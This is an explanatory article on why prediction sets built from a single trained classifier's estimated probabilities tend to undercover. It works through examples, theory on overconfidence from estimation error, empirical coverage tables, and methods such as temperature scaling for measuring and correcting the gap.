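# Why prediction sets from a single trained classifier cover too little, and how to correct them

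## Prediction sets and what their coverage means

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers first give every label a probability and then report the most probable one. The same probabilities can be used to build a prediction set, which is a group of labels meant to contain the true one at a rate the user picks in advance, usually 90% or 95%. The set has one label for an easy input and several for a hard one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic classifier. Even if stomach ache is the most likely diagnosis, the doctor still has to rule out stomach cancer, and a set that leaves out cancer helps only if the sets contain the true diagnosis as often as claimed.

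Prediction sets built in the obvious way from a classifier's probabilities tend to contain the true label less often than the user asked. The nominal coverage is the rate the user asks for, and the achieved coverage is the rate at which the sets contain the true label on new data. The coverage gap is the nominal coverage minus the achieved coverage, and a positive gap is called undercoverage. For example, if sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contain the true label for 86 of every 100 new inputs, the gap is 4 percentage points.

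### Two ways to build a set

Suppose a classifier labels the bird in a sound recording as a wren, a robin or a thrush. For one noisy recording, it assigns these labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Assume for now that these are the true probabilities, so 70% of recordings with exactly these features are of wrens.

The cumulative rule adds labels from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least the nominal level, here 0.90. Wren alone has probability 0.70, and adding robin brings the total to 0.95, so the set is {wren, robin}. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) note in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that when the probabilities are true, this is the smallest non-randomized set that contains the label with at least the required probability.

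The threshold rule keeps every label whose probability is at or above a cut-off, which is the same for all inputs. With a cut-off of 0.2, the noisy recording gets {wren, robin}; with 0.5, it gets {wren}. The right cut-off depends on all the inputs, because the 90% target is for average coverage over them. Suppose a fifth of recordings are noisy like this one and the rest are clear, with probabilities of 0.95 for the most probable bird and 0.03 and 0.02 for the others. A cut-off of 0.5 then gives every recording a single label, which is correct for 95% of the clear recordings and 70% of the noisy ones. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as required.

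Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, when the probabilities are known, no rule reaches the same overall coverage with fewer labels on average. The rule keeps its sets small by covering noisy recordings less often. It can also return an empty set. With a cut-off of 0.5, a recording with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets no label. One remedy Sadinle and colleagues give is to cap the cut-off at one divided by the number of labels (here a third), since at least one label always reaches that.

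### Rounding up, and the randomised set

Under the cumulative rule, the set {wren, robin} contains the true label 95% of the time, even though the user asked for 90% and the probabilities are perfect. The rule can add only whole labels, so their total probability usually exceeds the requested level, and coverage exceeds it by the same amount.

A randomised set removes the surplus by including the last label only some of the time. The probability of dropping that label is the overshoot divided by the label's probability. Here the overshoot is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and the last label, robin, has probability 0.25, so the set drops robin with probability 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The set is then {wren, robin} 80% of the time and {wren} otherwise, so its coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. For a clear recording, the probability of dropping the only label is 0.05 / 0.95, so the set is empty about one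 time in nineteen.

| Rule, with true probabilities | Coverage, noisy recordings | Coverage, clear recordings | Coverage, all recordings | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 70% | 95% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Cumulative to 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.20 |
| Cumulative to 90%, randomised | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.12 |

Few users want a set that depends on a random draw, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider randomisation of little practical importance, since it changes a set by at most one label. It matters more when measuring coverage. With few labels, the rounding surplus can be several percentage points, enough to hide a shortfall. Sets built without randomisation that cover 91% at a nominal 90% may still come from quite inaccurate probabilities.

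### Oracle sets and plug-in sets

The sets described so far are built from the true probabilities. These are called oracle sets, and nobody can build one outside simulations. In practice, people have a point-estimate classifier, a model trained once that gives one list of probabilities per input and no estimate of how far that list may be off. A plug-in set treats the estimated probabilities as the true ones and applies the same rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this approach "naive".

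If the classifier estimates 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 for the noisy recording, the plug-in set is {wren}. The estimate implies that this set contains the correct label 91% of the time, but it does so only 70% of the time. Such a classifier is overconfident, meaning that its probability for the top label is higher than the rate at which that label is correct. An estimate that errs the other way, say 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, produces a set with all three labels, which covers 100%. The two kinds of error need not cancel, so Romano and colleagues warn that substituting estimates into the oracle's rule gives no statistical guarantee.

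The shortfall can be small. Angelopoulos and colleagues built randomised plug-in sets with a nominal coverage of 90% for nine neural networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Actual coverage ranged from 88.5% to 89.6%. These conditions were fairly favourable to plug-in sets, because the team had first rescaled each network's probabilities on 20,000 held-out images.

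### Label randomness and sampling uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because its probabilities are estimated from limited data or because the outcome itself is random. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone who does not know this estimates the probability from the share of heads in ten tosses. The typical error of that estimate is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or about 13 percentage points, so seven or nine heads would be no surprise. After a thousand tosses the typical error is 1.3 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that no estimator in this problem can improve at a faster rate. However many tosses have been observed, the next one still has a 20% chance of landing tails.

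The unpredictability of the toss is label randomness, the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The error in the estimate reflects sampling uncertainty, because another ten tosses could have given a different one. The technical terms are aleatoric uncertainty for label randomness and epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) borrows an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful.

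Label randomness is irreducible only for a given set of features. A longer recording or a photograph of the bird might show whether it is a wren or a robin, and the true probabilities would then be different. Sampling uncertainty is one component of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate it from model uncertainty, which arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the true relationship. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong with any amount of data.

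Sampling uncertainty matters more when there is less data for each quantity to be learned. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) compares classification rules that plug in estimates with rules that allow for estimation error, and finds significant differences only when the training set is small or the number of classes is large.

### Sets for labels, intervals for probabilities

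A prediction set is a group of labels meant to contain the bird's actual species, whereas a confidence interval for a probability is a range of numbers, such as 0.62 to 0.78, meant to contain the true probability that the bird is a wren. The interval reflects sampling uncertainty and ideally shrinks towards 0.70 with more data. More data will not reduce the prediction set {wren, robin} to one label if both species really do occur among such recordings.

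In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) describe the extreme case where each of two labels has probability 0.5 for every input. The ideal interval for a label's probability is then the single point 0.5, but a 90% prediction set must contain both labels for at least 80% of inputs, even with infinite data. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) concludes that when two labels are this noisy, predicting the label is not a meaningful goal and one should estimate its probability instead.

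Suppose a method gives intervals that contain the true probability of a label at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber proved that, if no single input value has positive probability, those intervals must also contain the label itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. With noisy labels, they therefore stay wide at any sample size. A tighter measure of sampling uncertainty requires assumptions about the data or the model.

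### What the coverage is an average over

To interpret a coverage of 90%, one needs to know which inputs it averages over. Marginal coverage averages over all inputs, while conditional coverage is the coverage for a given input or group of inputs. The threshold rule in the table has a marginal coverage of 90% but a conditional coverage of 70% for noisy recordings, and the 70% is what matters to a user with a noisy recording.

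Both of these rates can describe a single trained classifier. We can also average them over repeated training samples, collecting new data and retraining each time, but that average can be misleading. Suppose we build a 90% plug-in set from ten tosses of the bent coin. About 38% of the time, nine or ten tosses land heads, so the estimated probability of heads is at least 0.90 and the set is {heads}, which contains the next toss 80% of the time. In practically every other case the set is {heads, tails}, which always contains the next toss. Average coverage is about 92%, above the nominal 90%, yet more than a third of training samples produce a set that covers only 80%.

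*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) makes the same point about formal guarantees, which usually average over both the training data and the new input. A 90% guarantee of this kind would still hold if one training sample in ten produced sets that never contain the true label and the other nine produced sets that always do. Someone who has trained one classifier has used only one training sample, which could be the one in ten.

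### Where the probabilities come from

Gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data, add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups using yes-or-no questions about their features and assigns a number to each group. Training starts with a constant score for every label. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In each round, the algorithm subtracts the current probabilities from the training labels (1 for the true label, 0 for the others), fits a new tree for each label to these differences, and adds a fraction of that tree's numbers to the scores. Training stops after perhaps several hundred rounds. Each number in each tree is calculated from the training examples in that group, sometimes only a few dozen, so a different training sample would have produced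 a different number.

A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, and ends with one score per label. Softmax again turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps that raise the probability of the true labels in the training data. For a large network, training can continue after the network classifies every training example correctly, pushing their true labels' probabilities towards 1. This is one way the network can become overconfident. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes softmax outputs as a heuristic notion of uncertainty that may be arbitrarily overfit.

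Either way the result is a list of numbers that add up to one. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) states that probabilistic predictors account for aleatoric uncertainty but do not represent epistemic uncertainty about the predicted probability. If one classifier predicts 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 from twenty similar training recordings and another predicts the same probabilities from twenty thousand, their plug-in sets are identical, because a plug-in set accounts for label randomness but not for sampling uncertainty.

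## How estimation error lowers coverage

A plug-in set ignores sampling uncertainty. As a result, such sets usually contain the true label less often than the user asked, even when the estimates that are too high exactly balance those that are too low.

### Balanced errors, unbalanced misses

For example, a recording can only be a wren or a robin, and the true probability of wren is 0.85. Depending on the training sample, the classifier estimates this probability as 0.80 or 0.90, each half the time, so its estimate is right on average. The user asks for randomised sets with a nominal coverage of 90%.

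When the estimated probability of wren is 0.80, the cumulative rule includes both labels, for a total of 1.00. This overshoots the nominal level by 0.10, and robin's estimated probability is 0.20, so the rule drops robin with probability 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. Wren is always in the set and robin is in it half the time, so coverage is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 92.5%. When the estimate is 0.90, wren alone reaches the nominal level exactly, and coverage is 85%. The average of the two is 88.75%, 1.25 points below the nominal 90%.

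In general, let p be the true probability of the top label and q its estimate, with q between 0.5 and 0.9. The set misses only if the true label is the other one (probability 1 − p) and the rule has dropped that label (probability 0.1 / (1 − q)). The miss rate is therefore 0.1(1 − p)/(1 − q), which is exactly 10% if q equals p.

| Estimated probability of wren (true value 0.85) | Chance that the set drops robin | Miss rate |
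|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 10.0% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 15.0% |

An estimate that is 0.05 too low lowers the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points, while one that is 0.05 too high raises it by 5. The miss rate increases faster as q grows, so it is a convex function of q. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. So if q averages out to p, never exceeds 0.9 and varies at all, the average miss rate is above 10%. For small errors, the excess is roughly 0.1 times the variance of q, divided by (1 − p)². In the example, that gives 1.1 points, close to the exact 1.25. Because the excess is roughly proportional to the variance, doubling the errors causes about four times as much loss of coverage.

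When the estimate q is above 0.9, the set contains either wren alone or nothing, and the miss rate becomes 1 − 0.9p/q. This curve bends the opposite way from the one below 0.9, so balanced errors raise coverage slightly. If the true probability is 0.95 and the estimates are 0.92 and 0.98 equally often, average coverage is 90.09%. The gain on very clear inputs offsets a little of the coverage lost on doubtful ones.

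Rounding up to whole labels can completely hide the coverage lost to estimation error. In the bent coin example, plug-in sets built from ten tosses cover about 92% on average, which is above the 90% target, but the oracle set is {heads, tails}, which covers 100%. When the last label is included at random to avoid rounding, the oracle covers exactly 90% and the plug-in sets cover only about 86%.

### Balanced is not the same as calibrated

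A classifier's probabilities can be right on average in two ways. For a fixed true probability, the estimates can average to that probability, as above. The classifier can also be calibrated, which means that for a fixed estimate, the label is correct as often as the estimate predicts. For example, among all inputs where a calibrated classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.80, that label is correct 80% of the time.

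Prediction sets keep their target coverage when the classifier is calibrated. Let c be the share of inputs with estimate q whose top label is right. In the two-label case, the sets for these inputs miss the true label at a rate of 0.1(1 − c)/(1 − q), which is 10% when c equals q. If the classifier is overconfident, c is below q and coverage falls short by 0.1(q − c)/(1 − q). Overconfidence of 5 points therefore lowers coverage by 5 points where the estimate is 0.90, but by only 1.25 points where it is 0.60, because there the set drops the second label only a quarter of the time.

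Balanced errors tend to produce overconfidence because they spread the estimates more widely than the true probabilities. An unusually high estimate is often high partly by chance, so its label is correct less often than estimated. Restoring calibration requires moving the estimates towards the middle by an amount that depends on how noisy they are.

### With many labels, luck decides which ones get in

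A decision tree can estimate each label's probability as that label's share of the training examples in a leaf, one of the tree's final groups. Suppose a leaf holds 20 training recordings, and each of ten species has a true probability of 0.1 there. Each species' share of the recordings is an unbiased estimate, since it averages 0.1 over repeated training samples.

Any one species is missing from the 20 recordings with probability 0.9^20, or about 12.2%. The species that appear have an estimated total probability of 100%, but their true total is only 1 − 0.9^20 = 87.8% on average. So even a set containing every species in the leaf's recordings has an average coverage below 90%.

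The actual 90% plug-in set is smaller still. It only has to include enough species to account for 18 of the 20 recordings, so it can usually leave out two species that occurred once. On average it contains about seven labels and covers about 70%, whereas the oracle set contains nine labels and covers 90%.

Estimation error lowers coverage because labels are selected by their estimated probabilities. A label that was overestimated by chance is more likely to enter the set, and the overestimate counts towards the 90%. Suppose the set consists of the k labels with the highest estimates. Their estimated total is at least as large as that of the k labels that are truly most probable. If the estimates are unbiased, the estimated total of the truly most probable k labels equals their true total on average, and no other k labels have a higher true total. The chosen labels therefore have, on average,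 an estimated total at least as high as their true one.

Gradient-boosted trees reduce the effect, since a single leaf with no training examples of a species lowers that species' probability only a little. But the selection still acts on any errors that remain in the final probabilities.

### How large the loss can be

The total variation distance between the estimated and true label probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences across labels. For any group of labels, the true and estimated total probabilities differ by at most this distance. A plug-in set has an estimated total of at least 90%, so its true total is at least 90% minus the distance. Average coverage over all inputs is therefore at least 90% minus the average distance.

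The bound is exact when the set contains all the labels that the classifier overestimated and no others. For the noisy recording that the classifier estimates at 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 instead of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the distance is 0.21, and the actual coverage of the set {wren} is 0.21 below the estimate. In the wren-or-robin example the distance is 0.05 for either estimate, and the bound of 85% is below the average coverage of 88.75%, because the bound assumes that every error lowers coverage. In the tree leaf the distance averages about 0.26, so the bound is 64%, while the actual coverage is about 70%.

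Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables*, prove a bound of the same form for plug-in sets when some outcomes are missing. Coverage is then at least the nominal level minus the average estimation error. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, gives a related result for conformal sets, whose cut-off comes from held-out labelled data. Coverage at a single input differs from average coverage by at most the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the method's score at that input and the score's cumulative distribution over all inputs.

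These bounds limit how much coverage can be lost but don't predict the actual loss. Nobody can compute the distance directly, because the true probabilities of real inputs are unknown, and a bound of this type holds equally for errors that raise coverage. Predicting how much coverage a given classifier is likely to lose requires knowing how its errors shrink with data.

### With few parameters the loss shrinks like 1/n

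For a model with a fixed number of parameters and n training examples, the coverage error of a plug-in method is classically of order 1/n. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021) review this result in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*. They treat a numerical outcome and write coverage as a smooth function of the estimated parameter. A Taylor expansion around the true value then leaves two terms of size 1/n, the bias of the estimate times the slope of the coverage function, and half the variance of the estimate times the function's curvature.

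The same expansion applies to the randomised set and the bent coin. The share of heads is an unbiased estimate, so the slope term averages to zero. The estimate's variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / n = 0.16/n, and the curvature of coverage at the true value is −0.2/(1 − 0.8)² = −5. Half the product of the variance and the curvature is −0.4/n, so the average shortfall is about 4 percentage points after ten tosses (the exact figure is nearer 3.6), 0.4 after a hundred and 0.04 after a thousand.

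After a thousand tosses, the sets built from one sample typically cover about 0.6 points more or less than 90%, a deviation about fifteen times the average shortfall. Someone who trains one small model on plenty of data will find the coverage a little too high about as often as a little too low. The deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the average shortfall.

The error of more flexible estimators also vanishes as the data grow, but at different rates. Sadinle and colleagues analyse plug-in versions of the threshold rule that estimate the label probabilities from nearest neighbours or local polynomials. Under standard regularity conditions, the resulting sets approach the optimal ones. To get a guarantee at a finite sample size, Sadinle and colleagues add an adjustment on held-out data.

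### With many parameters the loss becomes systematic

Modern models often have so many parameters that it is misleading to treat their number as fixed while the data grow. With n training examples, each estimated parameter adds a variance of roughly 1/n, so d parameters add roughly d/n in total. If d is a tenth of n, this total stays near 0.1 however large both are. But the random variation in the errors averages out across the many parameters, so nearly every training sample leads to about the same loss of coverage.

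Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, worked this out for logistic regression, a two-label classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. They proved that logistic regression is overconfident at every estimate above 0.5, even under conditions that favour it, where the labels come from a logistic model, the features are independent and normally distributed, and there are many more examples (n) than features (d). When d/n is small, the overconfidence is approximately d/n times a constant that depends on the estimate.

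The estimated weights can be wrong in length and in direction, and the proof treats these errors separately. Suppose the true weight vector has length 2, the estimated one is 5% longer, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. Inputs with an estimated probability of 0.80 have an estimated score of 1.39 before the logistic function. Their true scores average 1.39 × 0.95 / 1.05 = 1.25, which would mean a probability of about 0.78. But the true scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.62, because part of the true weight vector is perpendicular to the estimated one. The logistic function flattens as positive scores increase, so a score below the average lowers the probability more than a score equally far above it raises it. This reduces the average probability further, to about 0.76.

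If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.80 but the label is correct 76% of the time, the coverage of a randomised 90% set falls by 2 percentage points on those inputs. This is the same effect as in the two-label example, but here it follows from the training procedure instead of being assumed.

Simulations by Bai and colleagues with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples agreed closely with the theory, and overconfidence grew with d/n. They also trained five-label logistic regression on the first five categories of CIFAR10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features per image. The model was overconfident, and became more overconfident when they replaced the true labels with labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. Logistic regression was the correct model for those new labels, so a wrong choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. However, the five-label model has about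 15,000 weights, so the data were less plentiful than the number of features suggests.

### The size of the effect in regression

The most precise figures for coverage itself come from quantile regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. It fits a bound that outcomes should stay below at a chosen rate, such as an amount that 90% of patients' medical bills should not exceed. Coverage is the share of new outcomes below the bound.

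Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* that quantile regression at nominal level a covers about a − (a − 1/2)d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. The result assumes a correct linear model, normally distributed features and a small d/n, and it holds for any smooth noise distribution. At a nominal 90% with ten examples per feature, coverage falls by 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points, to about 86%.

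Estimation error lowers average coverage because, again, coverage is a concave function of the bound near its correct value. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90% bound lies 1.28 above the mean. Where the fitted bound is 0.3 too high, coverage rises to 94.3%. Where it is 0.3 too low, coverage falls further, to 83.7%, because outcomes are denser closer to the mean. If each error affects half the inputs, average coverage is 89%. The loss is proportional to the squared error of the estimated weights, which is the source of its dependence on d/n. Error in the intercept, the constant added to every prediction, can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise, but in this linear setting error in the weights always has the larger effect.

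Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, reproduced the effect at sample sizes common in practice. With 300 examples, the shortfall was already visible at 15 and 30 features. At 90 features, the bound failed more than 20% of the time instead of the requested 10%, in line with the formula's 22%. One remedy is to request a higher level. By the formula, a user with ten examples per feature should request about 94.4% to get 90%. Gibbs and colleagues found that choosing the level by cross-validation restored coverage when there were at least about ten examples per feature. With fewer, even requesting a level close to 100% was not enough.

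Coverage drops more with real data and neural networks. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% bounds on six data sets with a linear model and networks with 64 or 512 units per layer. They also trained a version of the 512-unit network in which only the last layer could change. The table gives average test coverage for four of the data sets over eight random splits.

| Data set | Features | Training examples | Linear | Small network | Wide network | Wide network, last layer only |
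|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community (crime rates) | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Star (school tests) | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Bike (rentals) | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| MEPS 21 (medical spending) | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

For the linear model on the Community data, the formula gives 87.5% coverage, and the measured coverage is about a point higher. The wide network covers less than the small one on all four data sets. Freezing all but the wide network's last layer recovers most of the lost coverage, which suggests that the number of trained parameters matters more than width. More examples do not reliably solve the problem, since the wide network still misses 27% of outcomes on MEPS 21 with over 12,000 examples.

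These percentages come from regression and do not carry over to classifiers. A network that memorises numerical outcomes can place its 90% bound right at the training values, which is an especially harmful form of overfitting. The ImageNet classifiers whose plug-in sets lost at most 1.5 points of coverage had been rescaled on held-out images.

### When the error goes the other way

Estimation error usually lowers coverage, but these arguments don't prove that it always does. Bai and colleagues note that in the classical setting, with few parameters and plenty of data, a single trained classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident.

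They also constructed a correctly specified model whose classifier is systematically underconfident, but only for estimates between 0.50 and 0.51. Their proof of overconfidence relies on the logistic curve flattening for positive scores, so they designed an S-shaped curve that steepens first. Any such curve has to flatten somewhere on its way to 1, and the classifier is overconfident wherever it does. This underconfidence hardly affects 90% prediction sets, because they usually contain both labels when the estimate is near 0.5.

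Regularisation is much more important in practice. It adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, which shrinks the weights and makes the probabilities less extreme. In the Taylor expansion for the coin, this corresponds to deliberately biasing the top label's estimate downward, so the slope term adds coverage.

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives exact formulas for logistic regression with such a penalty. The classifier is overconfident when the penalty is weak and underconfident when it is strong. Practitioners usually choose the penalty on validation data, and the classifier's confidence depends on what they minimise. Choosing by the logistic loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, mostly gave less overconfidence than choosing by the error rate. With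 few examples per feature, choosing by the logistic loss made the classifier mildly underconfident. With many examples and noisy labels, it gave more overconfidence than choosing by the error rate.

Without a penalty, overconfidence becomes extreme when data are scarce. In one setting, a linear rule can separate the training labels perfectly when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, and the weights then grow without limit. Among inputs that still get an estimate of 0.75, the label is right only half the time. With abundant data, the overconfidence at 0.75 levelled off at about 0.1 points instead of disappearing, because the labels came from a slightly different S-shaped curve than the one in the model. This remaining error is a small case of model uncertainty.

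*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows when a linear classifier is overconfident or underconfident, assuming two equally common labels whose features follow normal distributions with different centres. The classifier has a confidence level, which is the length of its weight vector, and an expertise level, which measures how well the vector's direction matches the best one. It is calibrated only when the two are equal. If the expertise is 2 and the confidence is 2.5, the classifier is overconfident, and an estimate of 0.90 is right about 85% of the time. If the confidence is 1.6, it is underconfident, and the same estimate is right about 94% of the time. Training does not guarantee that the two levels match, and the regularization penalty that best separates the labels is generally not the one that gives the best-calibrated probabilities.

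A classifier's confidence can still be matched to its accuracy after training. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) extends the theory to a broad class of losses and penalties. Its correction estimates the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors from the data, and softens the probabilities more when the angle is larger. In the setting of Clarté and colleagues, a classifier that averages over all weight vectors compatible with the data is exactly calibrated without any correction. Limited data therefore need not cause undercoverage if the probabilities reflect the resulting uncertainty.

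Nearly all of these theorems concern two labels. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explicitly excludes more than two and only conjectures how a multi-label classifier's scores are distributed. Berta and colleagues remark that a similar analysis is possible for several labels, where the correction has to rescale the scores with a matrix instead of a single number. The five-category image experiment agrees with the direction predicted by the two-label theory, but it measures only whether the top label is right. A prediction set for many labels also depends on the probabilities of labels ranked below the first. Selecting labels whose estimated probabilities are too high by chance causes a further loss of coverage that the two-label formulas do not include.

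## Measuring the gap and finding its cause

The formulas for lost coverage depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real classifier. But with labelled data, we can count how often the sets contain the true label. If they contain it too rarely, a few more comparisons can narrow down the cause.

### Counting covered labels

The count needs labelled examples that played no part in building the classifier. This rules out the training data and any validation data used to choose settings, decide when to stop training or correct the probabilities. Those choices suit the examples that guided them, so coverage tends to be higher on those examples than on new inputs.

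For each test example, the user calculates the chance that the randomised plug-in set contains the true label. Drawing the set at random and checking it would add noise. The chance is 1 if the true label comes before the last label in the set, 1 minus the dropping probability if it is the last label, and 0 if it is outside the set. With estimates of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for wren, robin and thrush, the chances are 1, 0.8 and 0. Averaging the chance for the true label over the test data gives the achieved coverage. Adding up the chances for all the labels gives the average set size for an example, here 1.8 labels. A report should give the size alongside the coverage, because sets that contain every label have 100% coverage but are useless.

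It is also worth measuring the coverage of whole-label sets, but it should be compared with the sets' average estimated total probability, not the nominal 90%. If that average is 94% and the sets cover 91%, the estimated totals are 3 points too high on average.

### How many test examples

Coverage is a proportion, so with a 90% target and n test examples its standard error is about √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). With 1,000 examples this is 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 1.9 points either way. A measured coverage of 88.5% has an interval of roughly 86.5% to 90.5%, which includes the target, so the classifier may have no gap. Narrowing the interval to one point either way requires 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.01², or about 3,500 examples, and narrowing it to half a point requires about 14,000.

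The formula assumes independent examples. If the test data contain ten recordings of each bird, the effective number of examples is closer to the number of birds.

Comparing two methods takes fewer examples if both are tested on the same data, because only inputs where exactly one method covers the true label contribute to the difference in coverage. If these make up 4% of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference is at most √(0.04 / 1,000), or 0.63 percentage points. With a separate test set for each method, it would be 1.3 points.

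### Several training samples

A large test set gives a precise coverage figure for one trained classifier, but it does not show whether another training sample would have given the same figure. Suppose five classifiers, each trained on its own sample and tested on its own 10,000 examples, cover 86.1%, 88.9%, 87.4%, 89.6% and 87.0%. The average is 87.8% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points, whereas the limited test data alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The standard error of the average is 0.64 points, and with only five values the 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, from 86.0% to 89.6%. The whole interval is below the 90% target, so the method itself falls short, by about two points on average, although the fourth classifier alone would have shown a gap of only 0.4 points.

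If the coverages were 84.0%, 91.0%, 90.5%, 89.5% and 90.0%, the average would be 89.0% and the interval would easily include 90%. The likelier explanation would then be that one model had low coverage by chance.

Few people have five separate training samples. Five-fold cross-validation trains five times on one dataset, leaving out a different fifth each time, but any two of its training sets share three quarters of their examples. The resulting classifiers therefore vary less than classifiers trained on independent samples would. Retraining a neural network on the same data with different random seeds measures variation from the training procedure but not from the choice of training data.

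### Gaps in image classifiers

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a protocol close to this one to measure the ImageNet gaps of 0.4 to 1.5 points. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 images to rescale the probabilities and another 20,000 to test the randomised sets. With 20,000 test images, the standard error of the measured coverage is 0.21 points, so a single trial can detect most of these gaps. All the trials used the same trained copy of each network, so they do not show how coverage would vary with retraining.

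The team repeated the experiment on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same categories, using 5,000 images for rescaling and 5,000 for testing. The table shows the results for all nine networks at a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Network | Top label correct, ImageNet | Coverage, ImageNet | Average labels | Top label correct, V2 | Coverage, V2 | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
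| ResNeXt101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 67.8% | 88.8% | 43.0 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 67.0% | 89.6% | 25.8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.4% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 65.7% | 89.4% | 28.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.1% | 89.4% | 11.2 | 65.3% | 89.5% | 29.9 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 11.8 | 63.4% | 89.4% | 30.3 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 89.5% | 13.4 | 58.8% | 89.7% | 31.9 |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 57.2% | 89.5% | 35.3 |
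| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 57.3% | 89.3% | 145.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 89.1% | 28.9 | 55.9% | 89.2% | 66.2 |

Accuracy does not predict the gap well. ResNeXt101 is the most accurate network but has the second-largest gap on ImageNet. Large sets can also cover too little, as the three networks with the largest sets have the three largest gaps. Inception's sets average 75 labels because the network spreads small probabilities over hundreds of unlikely categories, and Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the order among such categories is mostly random. Always taking about six of the most probable labels would have covered 90%.

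### Temperature scaling

The rescaling in these experiments was temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Equivalently, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too.

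For example, the classifier that is overconfident about the noisy recording estimates probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. With T = 2, each probability becomes its square root divided by the sum of the three square roots, which gives 0.70, 0.19 and 0.10. The top label now has its true probability, 0.70, but the other two should be 0.25 and 0.05. As a result, the randomised 90% set is nearly always {wren, robin}, which covers 95%.

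The user chooses T to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. A true label with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum being averaged, and one with probability 0.90 adds 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A modest held-out set is enough because T is the only number to fit. As a function of 1/T, the loss has a single minimum, which Berta and colleagues find by repeatedly halving an interval around the point where the slope is zero.

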